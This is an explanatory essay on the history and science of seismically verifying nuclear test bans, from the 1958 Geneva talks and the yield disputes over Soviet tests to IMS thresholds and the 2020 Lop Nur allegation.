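Errors in locating an event come mainly from not knowing exactly how fast the waves travelled. A 5 per cent error in speed over 500 km misplaces an event by 25 km. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 18 km, so a 25 km error could send inspectors to the wrong place. In December 1961 the United States fired a 3 kt device called GNOME about 350 m down in salt in New Mexico. Seismologists' calculations put it about 130 km down, deep enough to pass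 for an earthquake. The Soviet Union had proposed limiting inspections to 200 square kilometres around the estimated location, and the real site lay outside that area.

Analysts have since reduced these errors by measuring wave speeds region by region. They can reduce them further by comparing a new event with an earlier one nearby. The waves from both take almost the same path, so most of the error cancels, and the uncertainty in the events' relative positions can fall by a factor of 10 to 100.

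### Why the direction of first motion failed

Location alone identifies most earthquakes. Nobody can drill deep enough to explode a bomb tens of kilometres down, and an explosion in the sea would produce loud underwater sound. In one study of events of magnitude 4.5 and above, depth or a position well out to sea was enough to rule out 90 per cent as explosions. The other 10 per cent were shallow and on or near land, where a state could have tested a bomb.

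In July and August 1958, Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts to decide how to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. Their only nuclear data came from the RAINIER test. They chose to use the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the first P-wave should lift the ground at every station. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which pushes rock outward in some directions and pulls it inward in others, so at some stations the ground should drop first.

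The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events as small as 1 kiloton would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with an array of about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Both sides recommended a system based on his proposal, although the Soviets estimated that it would leave 20 events a year unexplained and the Americans estimated 100.

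The agreement lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States fired a series of underground tests in Nevada, two of which produced seismic records good enough to assess the network. To be readable, the first motion had to be at least three times as large as the noise, rather than twice as large, as the experts had assumed. In January 1959 the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that Penney's network would reach 90 per cent only for events of about 20 kt.

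Carl Romney, a seismologist working for the US Air Force, then gave Congress a much worse forecast, estimating that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5 kt explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number in those two countries was about zero. Richards and Zavales trace the error to several of his assumptions. He assumed there were 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 and above, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He also assumed that a dense network could reliably detect earthquakes only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, but even a sparser one can detect them down to 3 to 3.5. Finally, he overestimated the yield that a given magnitude represented.

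The earthquake count was too high by a factor of less than three, which could not have turned zero into hundreds. A more important reason was probably that Romney, like almost everyone in the negotiations, relied on the P-wave alone. The wave's first motion could rule out an explosion but not confirm one. If the ground clearly dropped at one station, the event was an earthquake, but the absence of a drop proved nothing, because noise might have hidden it or there might have been no station in the right direction. Every small earthquake without a clear drop therefore remained a suspected explosion. A country hosting a station could also make an earthquake look like an explosion, or the reverse, by switching a few wires, so the West refused to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

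The forecast mattered because the number of unexplained events determined how many inspections the West demanded. In 1960 and 1961 the United States wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory. By late 1962 it would accept eight to ten, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered only two or three. Seismologists could soon identify most of the disputed earthquakes without inspections.

### Comparing body waves with surface waves

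The pessimism of 1959 led to more money for research. An American panel under Lloyd Berkner recommended raising US spending on seismology from about $0.7 million to about $18 million a year. Congress provided roughly that much through Project VELA, and the worldwide network of standard seismographs grew to about 125 stations. Six of its first stations, and one in Sweden, recorded the first Soviet underground test in October 1961. VELA's researchers also counted Soviet earthquakes again using newer data and found about 40 shallow ones a year above magnitude 4.75, compared with the old estimate of 100.

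The new records let seismologists compare different waves from the same event. Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who had specialised in quarry blasts, noticed that nuclear explosions often produced a strong P-wave and no visible S-wave. But many other explosions did produce S-waves, so surface waves proved a more reliable test. In 1963 James Brune and colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions whose regional waves were of similar size, and found that most of the earthquakes had produced surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any explosion. Earthquakes generate these slow waves much more efficiently because they shear rock along a fault that may be kilometres long, whereas an explosion is a brief outward push from a small source.

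Seismologists developed a discriminant, a measurement that separates explosions from earthquakes, by comparing two magnitudes. Body-wave magnitude, mb, comes from the P-wave, and surface-wave magnitude, Ms, comes from the surface wave. At the same mb, an explosion typically has a lower Ms than an earthquake. An American nuclear test in the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, had an Ms of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1. Because the scale is logarithmic, that difference of 2.2 means the earthquake's surface waves would have been about 160 times (10^2.2) as large. Robert Liebermann and Paul Pomeroy then applied the method to two events in southern Algeria and correctly identified both as nuclear tests.

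Most comparisons are less clear than the Aleutian one. A study of Nevada completed in 1971 found an average gap of 0.8 units, which still means that an earthquake's surface waves were more than six times as large as an explosion's. More importantly, the two groups remained separate below mb 4, so the physical difference that the method relies on persists in smaller events. The practical limit is noise, because surface waves from events below about mb 4 are usually too weak to measure at distant stations.

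### Identifying smaller events

Closer stations have largely overcome the difficulty of identifying events too small to produce measurable surface waves far away. They record high-frequency P-waves and S-waves from these events, and an explosion's P-wave is much larger relative to its S-wave than an earthquake's. In October 2006 a station at Mudanjiang, in north-eastern China, recorded North Korea's first nuclear test from 373 km away. The P-wave was strong and the S-wave weak, the opposite of what the same station had recorded from a magnitude 4 earthquake at a similar distance. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives examples of regional signals that identify explosions as small as a few tonnes.

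This P/S ratio needs local calibration. In parts of the Middle East, for example, the rock absorbs S-waves more than P-waves, which can make an earthquake look like an explosion until analysts correct for it. The ratio also cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, because a large chemical charge fired all at once produces the same seismic signal. Analysts can often recognise mine blasts, which usually consist of many small charges fired in sequence, but proving that an explosion was nuclear requires other evidence, such as radioactive gas.

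Waveform cross-correlation looks for weak repeats of a known event. A computer slides the recording of an earlier event, the template x, along the new record y and calculates at each position

$$C = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2\,\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

C is 1 when the two have exactly the same shape, regardless of size, and close to 0 when y is unrelated noise. C can therefore be used to detect a signal smaller than the noise around it. Norwegian researchers used the record of an mb 3.5 earthquake to find events 600 km away as small as mb 0.5, whose waves are a thousand times smaller.

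That is an unusually good result, and Hafemeister puts the typical gain at 0.5 to 1 unit. Even so, Kitov reports that in exercises at the Vienna data centre, cross-correlation found 50 to 100 per cent more events than the official bulletin contained. The method is seriously limited for treaty monitoring because, at a frequency of one cycle a second, the new event has to lie within about 10 km of the old one. It is therefore very good at finding another test at a known site, but much less useful for finding a first test somewhere new.

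### How the threshold fell

The CTBTO in Vienna runs the International Monitoring System (IMS), the sensor network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The planned network includes 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which send data on request. The table compares the IMS's detection threshold with earlier estimates, all for explosions that the tester does not try to muffle.

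| Date | Network | Smallest explosion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Existing stations | 20 kt, to detect and identify 90% | Richards and Zavales |
| August 1958 | Geneva design, as first agreed | 5 kt, on the same terms | Richards and Zavales |
| January 1959 | Geneva design, after new American tests | 20 kt | Richards and Zavales |
| Early 1960s | One new American array, in Oklahoma | 1 kt to detect, 5 kt to identify | Richards and Zavales |
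| Late 1960s | Worldwide standard network, comparing Ms with mb | mb 4.5, or about 1 to 4 kt, to identify | Richards and Zavales |
| 2002, forecast | Complete IMS | 30 to 60 tonnes to detect in most of Europe, Asia and northern Africa | National Academy of Sciences |
| 2007, in operation | IMS with 38 primary stations | 90 to 220 tonnes in Europe, Asia and northern Africa; 220 to 560 tonnes worldwide | National Research Council |
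| February 2026 | IMS | About 500 tonnes | CTBTO statement |

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitors had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, even though none of the control posts planned in Geneva had been built. They calculate that the Geneva network could have monitored the world down to about mb 3. American officials had considered it inadequate mainly because they misjudged what its data could reveal.

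The last three rows measure different things, so they don't show that the network got worse. The 2002 figure is a forecast for a complete network in the regions it covers best. The 2007 figures are for an incomplete network and use more cautious conversions from magnitude to yield, and the National Research Council considered the two capabilities quite similar. The CTBTO's 500 tonnes is close to the 560 tonnes calculated for regions where the rock transmits waves poorly, so it is probably a conservative figure for the whole world. The United States can detect smaller explosions in the countries it watches most closely, where the Council put the publicly known US threshold at about 20 tonnes.

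### What happened with real events

North Korea's six nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017, are the most obvious check on these figures. The IMS detected all of them. The first had a yield below one kiloton and a magnitude of 4.1, and 22 seismic stations recorded it although the network was far from complete. The second, in 2009, had a magnitude of 4.5, and 61 stations recorded it. Records of small chemical explosions in the region suggest that nearby stations could have detected a test there with a yield of about 2 tonnes.

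North Korea's tests were harder to identify as explosions than to detect. The Vienna centre automatically screens out events that look like earthquakes so that governments can concentrate on the rest. Its main rule compared surface-wave magnitude (Ms) with body-wave magnitude (mb), and under that rule both the 2006 and 2009 tests came close to passing as earthquakes. The method had worked for four decades but nearly failed on the first two tests at a new site, and the centre adopted a stricter rule in 2010. Analysts would probably not have mistaken the 2006 test for an earthquake, because the ratio of its P waves to its S waves clearly identified it as an explosion. Both tests were also fairly easy cases, since North Korea announced them and natural earthquakes above magnitude 4 occur there only once every few years.

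No station detected the two further tests that India announced on 13 May 1998. India said that both were below a kiloton, and Hafemeister gives their claimed yield as 0.8 kt. The station at Nilore in Pakistan had recorded India's test two days earlier at more than 1,000 times the noise level. From this the National Academy of Sciences concluded that any signal on 13 May was at least 500 times smaller than the earlier one. Hafemeister converts this limit to about 30 tonnes. An explosion in loose, dry ground can be roughly ten times larger than one in hard rock and still go undetected, which would raise the limit to about 300 tonnes. The tests were therefore probably much smaller than India claimed, although seismic records cannot show whether they took place at all.

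Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, provide a larger sample. Between 1961 and 1989, 340 underground nuclear tests took place there, and Western seismologists recorded most of them from a distance. After the Soviet Union broke up, researchers gained access to records from Central Asian stations 500 to 1,500 km from the site and found 26 tests that the West had missed, most of them below a kiloton. Excluding devices fired simultaneously with another, they could find no signal for only two tests with yields above one tonne. The stations used old analogue instruments, so their success owed much more to being close than to advanced technology.

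The best-known false alarm is the magnitude 3.5 Kara Sea event of 16 August 1997. Within days, seismologists outside government had placed it about 100 km from the Novaya Zemlya test site. But two weeks after the event, the US State and Defense Departments said it had "explosive characteristics", and after a month American agencies still called it unresolved.

Hafemeister lists six independent reasons to conclude that the event was an earthquake. One is its location. Another is that the S-wave reached a station in northern Finland 8 seconds further behind the P-wave than after Soviet tests, which put the source some 80 to 100 km farther from the station than the test site. At high frequencies, neither the strength of the signal nor its P/S ratio matched an explosion. A small aftershock four hours later produced almost the same waveform, which would be very unlikely if the first event had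 been an explosion. An earthquake at the same place in 1986 had also produced a similar waveform.

Hafemeister blames the mistake on the American agencies, not the monitoring network, and suggests that sharing data with more outside experts would have prevented it. The outsiders quickly reached the right answer, which supports this. But seismologists needed several months to establish that an event of about magnitude 2.5 near the same test site, on 31 December 1992, was an earthquake.

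### The network in 2026

The CTBTO had certified only three IMS stations by October 2000, but 264 by February 2011. Ringdal and colleagues count 303 certified facilities in November 2021, out of a planned 337. These totals include laboratories and sensors for sound and radioactivity. Construction has slowed sharply, and some of the remaining sites are politically or geographically difficult. Completing the primary seismic network would lower the detection threshold in Asia and much of Africa by only 0.1 to 0.2 magnitude units, so the missing stations matter less than one might expect from their number.

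Using the existing auxiliary stations continuously would probably achieve more. Hafemeister estimates a gain of 0.25 to 0.5 units. The change would be technically simple, but under the treaty these stations supply data on request, and their host countries pay for them. In 2012, the National Research Council found no sign that member states were considering a change.

Staffing also limits the system. A computer can list an event within about an hour, but analysts have to correct the list. *Beyond the bomb* (Oleson, 2015) reports that they review 100 to 300 events on an ordinary day and sometimes more than 1,000. In 2012 they worked only business hours and took about ten days to produce a reviewed bulletin. The treaty would require one in about two days if it entered into force. Analysts need up to a year of training to become proficient, and the organisation limits most employees to seven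 years of service.

This monitoring depends on money from member states. The budget was about $126 million in 2015. The United States, the largest contributor, had fallen $24 million behind on its payments by October 2007 and lost its vote in the commission that oversees the work. In August 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that funding problems were threatening the monitoring, as the European Union again urged the remaining states to ratify the treaty.

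## Measuring the size of an explosion

Under a ban on all tests, monitors only have to establish that a nuclear explosion took place. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 allowed underground tests of up to 150 kt, so monitors also had to measure yield. Detection was easy at that size. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts a 150 kt test at about magnitude 6.1, which stations all over the world can record. It was harder to tell a legal 140 kt test from an illegal 200 kt one, because their seismic records differ only slightly, in the size of the waves. How that size translates into yield depends on the rock. American officials used the wrong conversion for years and accused the Soviet Union of violations that probably never happened.

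Seismology had little to do with the choice of a 150 kt limit. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kt and that President Nixon proposed 100 kt in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 kt because the Secretary of Defense insisted on it. The limit took effect on 31 March 1976, and both countries said they would observe it, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990.

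### From magnitude to yield

Analysts measure the height A of the P-wave on each station's record and the time T that one cycle takes, and calculate

$$m_b = \log_{10}(A/T) + C$$

where C corrects for the station's distance. They average the results from many stations and convert the average into a yield Y, using earlier explosions of known size. Seismologists have published these relations for Nevada and for Balapan, part of the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, with Y in kilotons:

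$$\text{Nevada:}\quad m_b = 3.92 + 0.81\log_{10}Y$$

$$\text{Balapan:}\quad m_b = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10}Y$$

A lawful Soviet test at the 150 kt limit has an mb of 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(150), or about 6.08. An analyst who applies the Nevada relation to that magnitude gets a yield of about 467 kt, three times the limit. The same mistake would make every Balapan test above about 44 kt look like a violation. The National Academies give a slightly different pair of relations, which would make a 150 kt test look like one of about 420 kt, so the problem does not depend on the exact figures.

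The cause is the rock deep under the test sites. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains that Nevada is geologically young and active. The deep rock there is hot, possibly partly molten, and absorbs much of a P-wave's energy. Kazakhstan sits on old, cold rock that transmits P-waves strongly. The original American conversion was based on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where the deep rock also weakens the waves.

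American analysts had evidence of the problem from one of their own tests. In 1965 the United States fired an 80 kt device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, where the underlying rock is colder than in Nevada. The Nevada formula gave an estimated yield of 300 kt.

### Half a correction

The US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet yields well above the 150 kt limit as soon as it took effect. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously accepted that the magnitudes of Soviet tests needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested.

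*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that the government subtracted 0.2 from Soviet magnitudes, although the evidence already pointed to a correction of at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk. In the example above, subtracting 0.2 lowers the estimate for a lawful 150 kt test from 467 kt to about 265 kt, which still looks like a clear violation. Subtracting 0.40 lowers it to 150 kt.

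The panel chose the low figure to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. This reduced the chance of missing a violation but raised the chance of reporting a false one. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the government increased the correction several times over the next decade. One important revision came shortly before May 1986, when the seismologist Paul Richards told Congress about it.

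The accusations continued anyway. From 1981 until 1990 the executive branch repeatedly reported "likely" Soviet violations, and outside critics made the same charge, for example in the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984). Their two main arguments were that several Soviet tests had larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kt, and that the largest tests in Kazakhstan had grown markedly around 1978. They reasoned that if the Soviet Union had been testing up to the limit before then, it must have been exceeding it afterwards.

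The first argument fails once analysts correct properly for the rock. The second depends on a guess about Soviet behaviour. The Soviet Union may have started well below the limit, or may have moved its larger tests from the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya to Kazakhstan.

Surface waves provided a separate check, because they largely bypass the hot rock that weakens P-waves under Nevada. For 33 Soviet explosions, Evernden and Marsh found that yields calculated from P-waves with the Nevada relation were three to four times those calculated from surface waves. P-wave travel times, which also depend on how hot the rock is, pointed to a correction of about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

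Even with that correction, the estimated yields of five of the largest tests averaged about 175 kt. Evernden and Marsh suspected small errors in the conversion. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues used different magnitudes and a correction of 0.35, and got an average of about 150 kt for the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. The seismic evidence therefore ruled out a programme of tests at two or three times the limit, but not an occasional test slightly above it. The two governments had agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

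The most persuasive support for the Soviet side came from Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons. Its statistical studies found that Soviet testing was consistent with a 150 kt limit. When the Office of Technology Assessment applied the same method to both countries, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, as did roughly the same number of American tests. Some estimates will always fall above the limit if a country tests right up to it.

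### Errors that average out and errors that do not

American officials generally described their estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150 kt test should fall between 75 and 300 kt. In 1987 a Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kt might therefore have had a yield of 300 kt. That is possible, but if the error is random, a 300 kt test has only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kt or less, and the testing state cannot know in advance whether the estimate will be too high or too low.

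A smaller violation is less risky. A 200 kt test would measure 150 kt or less about one time in five. But a state that wants to develop weapons above the limit will probably need several tests, and averaging shrinks random errors just as it shrinks noise in an array. If each of n independent estimates has an error factor K, their average has an error factor of

$$F = K^{1/\sqrt{n}}$$

For ten tests and a factor of two, F is about 1.25. The average estimate for ten 200 kt tests would then very probably lie between 160 and 250 kt, which is above the limit.

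An error in calibration does not shrink as tests accumulate. Leaving out 0.2 units of correction multiplies every estimate by about 1.8, whether there are ten tests or 200. More data only makes analysts more confident in the wrong answer. A compliant state can therefore build up a long, consistent record of apparent violations.

The remedy is to record a few explosions of known yield at the site in question, which the United States could not do in Kazakhstan without Soviet help. Under the treaty's original protocol, each side would give the other the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. Senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, so the data that would have improved the measurements stayed secret until June 1988. A reasonable objection to the exchange was that neither side could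 check the yields it received, and a state that understated its yields would make all its later tests look smaller.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The United States was sometimes the side that held back. In 1979 it proposed putting an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviet Union accepted a few months later, but by then it had sent troops into Afghanistan, and new American export controls prevented the United States from supplying the equipment.

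Private scientists were the first foreigners to set up seismometers around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Cochran, who was then at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, recounts that the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov told his American colleague Frank von Hippel in October 1985 that Moscow would allow it. The NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement in May 1986 and installed three temporary stations around the site.

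The Soviet Union suspended nuclear testing from August 1985 to February 1987, so at first the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record, but they could still show how well the local rock transmitted seismic waves. In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions in the region. The stations probably mattered more as a precedent than as a source of yield data. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a larger programme with the Soviet Academy, with about 20 stations planned.

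In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the U.S. Geological Survey install 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the proposal, while a Defense Department official complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

### Measuring yield with a cable

President Reagan wanted a different method, CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave inside the rock before it becomes a seismic wave. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into the second hole. The shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it from the bottom up. A recorder on the surface sends pulses down the cable and times their return, which shows how much of the cable is still intact. From this, analysts calculate how far the shock wave has spread at each moment.

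They then fit a formula from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. With the radius R in metres, the time t in thousandths of a second and the yield Y in kilotons, one version is

$$R = 6.29\,Y^{1/3}\left(\frac{t}{Y^{1/3}}\right)^{0.475}$$

One thousandth of a second after an explosion, the shock wave has a radius of about 15 m if the yield is 150 kt and about 17 m if it is 300 kt. Distinguishing a test at the 150 kt limit from one at twice the limit therefore means detecting a difference of about 2 m, hundreds of metres underground. At a fixed time, the formula makes yield proportional to roughly the 5.7th power of the radius, so an error of 1 m at a radius of 17 m changes the estimate by about a third. Technicians therefore have to survey the second hole very accurately.

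CORRTEX also needs calibration. Its yield formula was fitted to past American tests and works only during a brief interval when the type of rock makes little difference. For a 62 kt test in granite, estimates taken over a wide interval ranged from 45 to 175 kt and averaged 110 kt, while analysts who knew which part of the record to use got 60 kt. The shape of the container holding the bomb can also distort the result, so the method requires rules about how the other side sets up its test. Foreign staff may also have to spend about ten weeks at the site before the test.

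Seismologists could match its accuracy by combining measurements of P-waves, surface waves and Lg waves (a type of regional wave), whose random errors are largely independent. By the averaging formula above, three such measurements, each with an error factor of 2, give a combined error factor of about 1.5. The table gives error factors for yields near the limit, all at 95 per cent confidence.

| Method | Error factor | Source |
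|---|---|---|
| P-waves alone, Soviet site not calibrated | 2 | Van der Vink and Paine |
| Several kinds of wave, Soviet site not calibrated | 1.5 to 1.6 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Several kinds of wave, Soviet site calibrated | 1.3 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| CORRTEX at a Soviet site, in familiar rock | 1.3 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| CORRTEX in Nevada | 1.2 | Office of Technology Assessment |

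The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would be most useful for calibrating the site, after which seismometers could measure yields there. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration promoted CORRTEX partly to delay a ban on all tests, because a cable in a prepared hole cannot detect a secret explosion. Neither was neutral, since Paine worked for the NRDC and van der Vink had directed the Office's study. But they quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a test ban, as writing in 1988 that some of the ban's opponents in government regarded these limitations as virtues.

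### The Joint Verification Experiment

At their summit in December 1987 the two governments agreed to try out their methods together. Each would conduct one nuclear test while scientists from both countries measured it at the test site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

The Nevada result was awkward for the United States because CORRTEX measured the American test at 155 to 163 kt, above the legal limit of 150 kt, according to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had given 140 kt, and it mocked the American "violation". The chief American negotiator said the yield was clearly below 150 kt. He may well have been right, since a reading of 163 kt with an error factor of 1.3 is compatible with a true yield as low as 125 kt, but Soviet tests had deserved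 the same allowance for error.

Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used body waves and surface waves to calculate a yield of 113 kt for the test at Semipalatinsk, very close to the measurements made on site. They put the error factor at 1.62 with 95 per cent confidence. Because they used conversions that seismologists had worked out before the experiment, the agreement also supported the earlier conclusion that past Soviet tests had complied, although it came from only one explosion. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many older tests. A station in Norway had recorded usable Lg waves from four of them, and all four measurements fell within 30 per cent of the published yields.

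On the day of the Soviet test, the White House issued a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) declaring CORRTEX effective and saying that Moscow should now accept its routine use. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the experiment's main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists.

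Negotiators then wrote a new protocol, which according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation provides for seismic and on-site measurement of tests with planned yields above 50 kt. In its February 1990 annual report on Soviet compliance, the US government dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September, and ratification followed on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so the United States never used the new procedures on a Soviet explosion.

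## Detecting a test whose seismic signal has been reduced

The detection thresholds and yield formulas described so far apply to a bomb in close contact with rock. A state that wants to hide a test can fire the bomb inside a large underground cavity instead, which weakens the seismic waves. Seismologists call this decoupling. The United States and the Soviet Union each tried it with a nuclear device, and in February 2026 the United States accused China of using it to conceal a test.

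In an ordinary underground test, the explosion crushes the surrounding rock and deforms it permanently, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas expands before it pushes on the walls, so the pressure is low enough for the rock to flex and spring back. The bomb releases just as much energy, but much less of it leaves the cavity as seismic waves.

### From a factor of 300 to a factor of 70

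Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted nuclear weapons development, complained that the experts at the 1958 Geneva conference had not discussed deliberate evasion. He wrote that in a contest with the police, "the bootlegger has a great advantage". Within months of the conference, Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that exploding a bomb in an underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. If he was right, monitors could detect only the very largest tests. But in March 1959 the Berkner panel on seismology concluded that a cavity could probably make an explosion look ten times smaller, depending on the rock.

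Latter and Hans Bethe, another American physicist, presented the theory to Soviet scientists in Geneva later that year. Richards and Zavales quote Bethe's recollection that the Russians "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", which implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. The Soviet side eventually accepted the theory but argued that nobody had shown it would work in practice. Small British TNT explosions in cavities that summer had provided some evidence that it would. In March 1960 the United States followed with COWBOY, a larger series of chemical explosions that also supported the theory, although the signal was reduced by a factor of less than 300.

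The first nuclear trial of reducing a test's seismic signal by firing in a cavity was STERLING, in December 1966. The United States fired a device of about 0.38 kt in a cavity left by an earlier, larger test in a Mississippi salt dome. The cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the National Research Council, in a 2012 study, called this the largest reduction on record and expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock.

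In 1976, the Soviet Union fired a larger device in a salt cavity at Azgir, in western Kazakhstan. Kitov (2026) writes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that the cavity hid this explosion from observers outside the country. That is doubtful, since Western seismologists have published a magnitude of about 4.1 for it. Kitov also reports that long, tunnel-like cavities reduced the signal from chemical explosions by a factor of only 5 to 10. No published experiment has approached Latter's theoretical factor of 300.

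### Why hiding a test is harder than muffling it

A tester who weakens the seismic signal must still hide other evidence. The National Academy of Sciences' 2002 study pointed out that the tester has to dig the cavity and dispose of the rock without being seen by satellite. The explosion also must not leak radioactive gas, which a single air sampler might detect. Kitov notes that gas can escape through cracks in hard rock even when the seismic signal is too weak to detect, whereas thick salt can seal it in. A state without suitable salt therefore faces a greater risk of leaks as well as a smaller reduction in the seismic signal.

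The tester also cannot know the reduction in advance. A tester who expects a factor of 70 but gets 20 produces waves 3.5 times as large as planned, and the bomb may explode with more energy than its designers predicted. The 2012 study called this uncertainty a difficult technical challenge. The only sure way to measure the reduction is to carry out the test, and a mistake would then reveal the test. Given all these obstacles, the 2002 study judged that nobody could be confident of hiding an underground explosion larger than 1 or 2 kt.

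### The signal of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said that China had used decoupling to hide its testing and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. The State Department had expressed concern about Lop Nur, China's test site, since 2019, but Liang describes DiNanno's statement as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test-ban treaty. Both countries have signed the treaty, but neither has ratified it. According to KRDO, a former senior official told CNN that the government had declassified its information about the test.

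Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw presented the seismic evidence on 17 February. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported his statement that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, about 720 km away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Orda.kz's *Earthquake Recorded in Kazakhstan in 2020 May Have Been China’s Nuclear Test* identifies the station as PS23 and adds that Yeaw also ruled out a mining blast.

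This event was very small. The ten tests China conducted at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026), so even the weakest produced waves about 140 times as large.

The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* points out that PS23 belongs to the International Monitoring System. The public American case therefore rests on data from a network whose operator, the CTBTO, declined to support it. On the day of the accusation, the CTBTO (2026) said that its system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion, and that later analysis had not changed that finding.

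Eleven days later, the CTBTO (2026) reported that its system had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart at 9:18 UTC. Both were far below the 500 tonnes at which it can identify a test, so it could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. This was compatible with its first statement, which was easy to misread as a finding that nothing had happened. Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, had already cited the first statement as full proof that the accusation was groundless, in an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). He also accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. Because the network cannot identify small explosions, its data cannot show that a state did not carry one out.

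The second event is hard to interpret. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* notes that two closely spaced jolts can come from an explosion and the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. A collapse would be somewhat surprising after a well-decoupled test, which is supposed to leave the rock intact. The CTBTO's coordinates also put the two events about 59 km apart. Location errors for such weak signals may be large enough to explain that distance, but then neither event can be confidently placed at the test site.

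NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that runs the country's seismic arrays, examined the signal independently and found the high P/S ratio typical of an explosion. But small earthquakes can look the same at a single station, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Ben Dando, its head of verification, said the evidence was not conclusive (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the United States had intelligence beyond the public seismic data.

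Kitov searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 for events that the official bulletin had missed. He used cross-correlation, with 76 earlier events as templates, over an area roughly the size of France that includes Lop Nur. The bulletin listed only one event in that area, which had a magnitude of 3.87 and was unrelated. Kitov's method produced 30, including 12 on 22 June. Most came from places with a history of seismic or industrial activity, and 20 of the 30 occurred between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggests mining. During those hours, there was about one event every 80 minutes. The disputed signal also arrived in that part of the day, so it could quite plausibly have coincided with ordinary blasting somewhere in the region.

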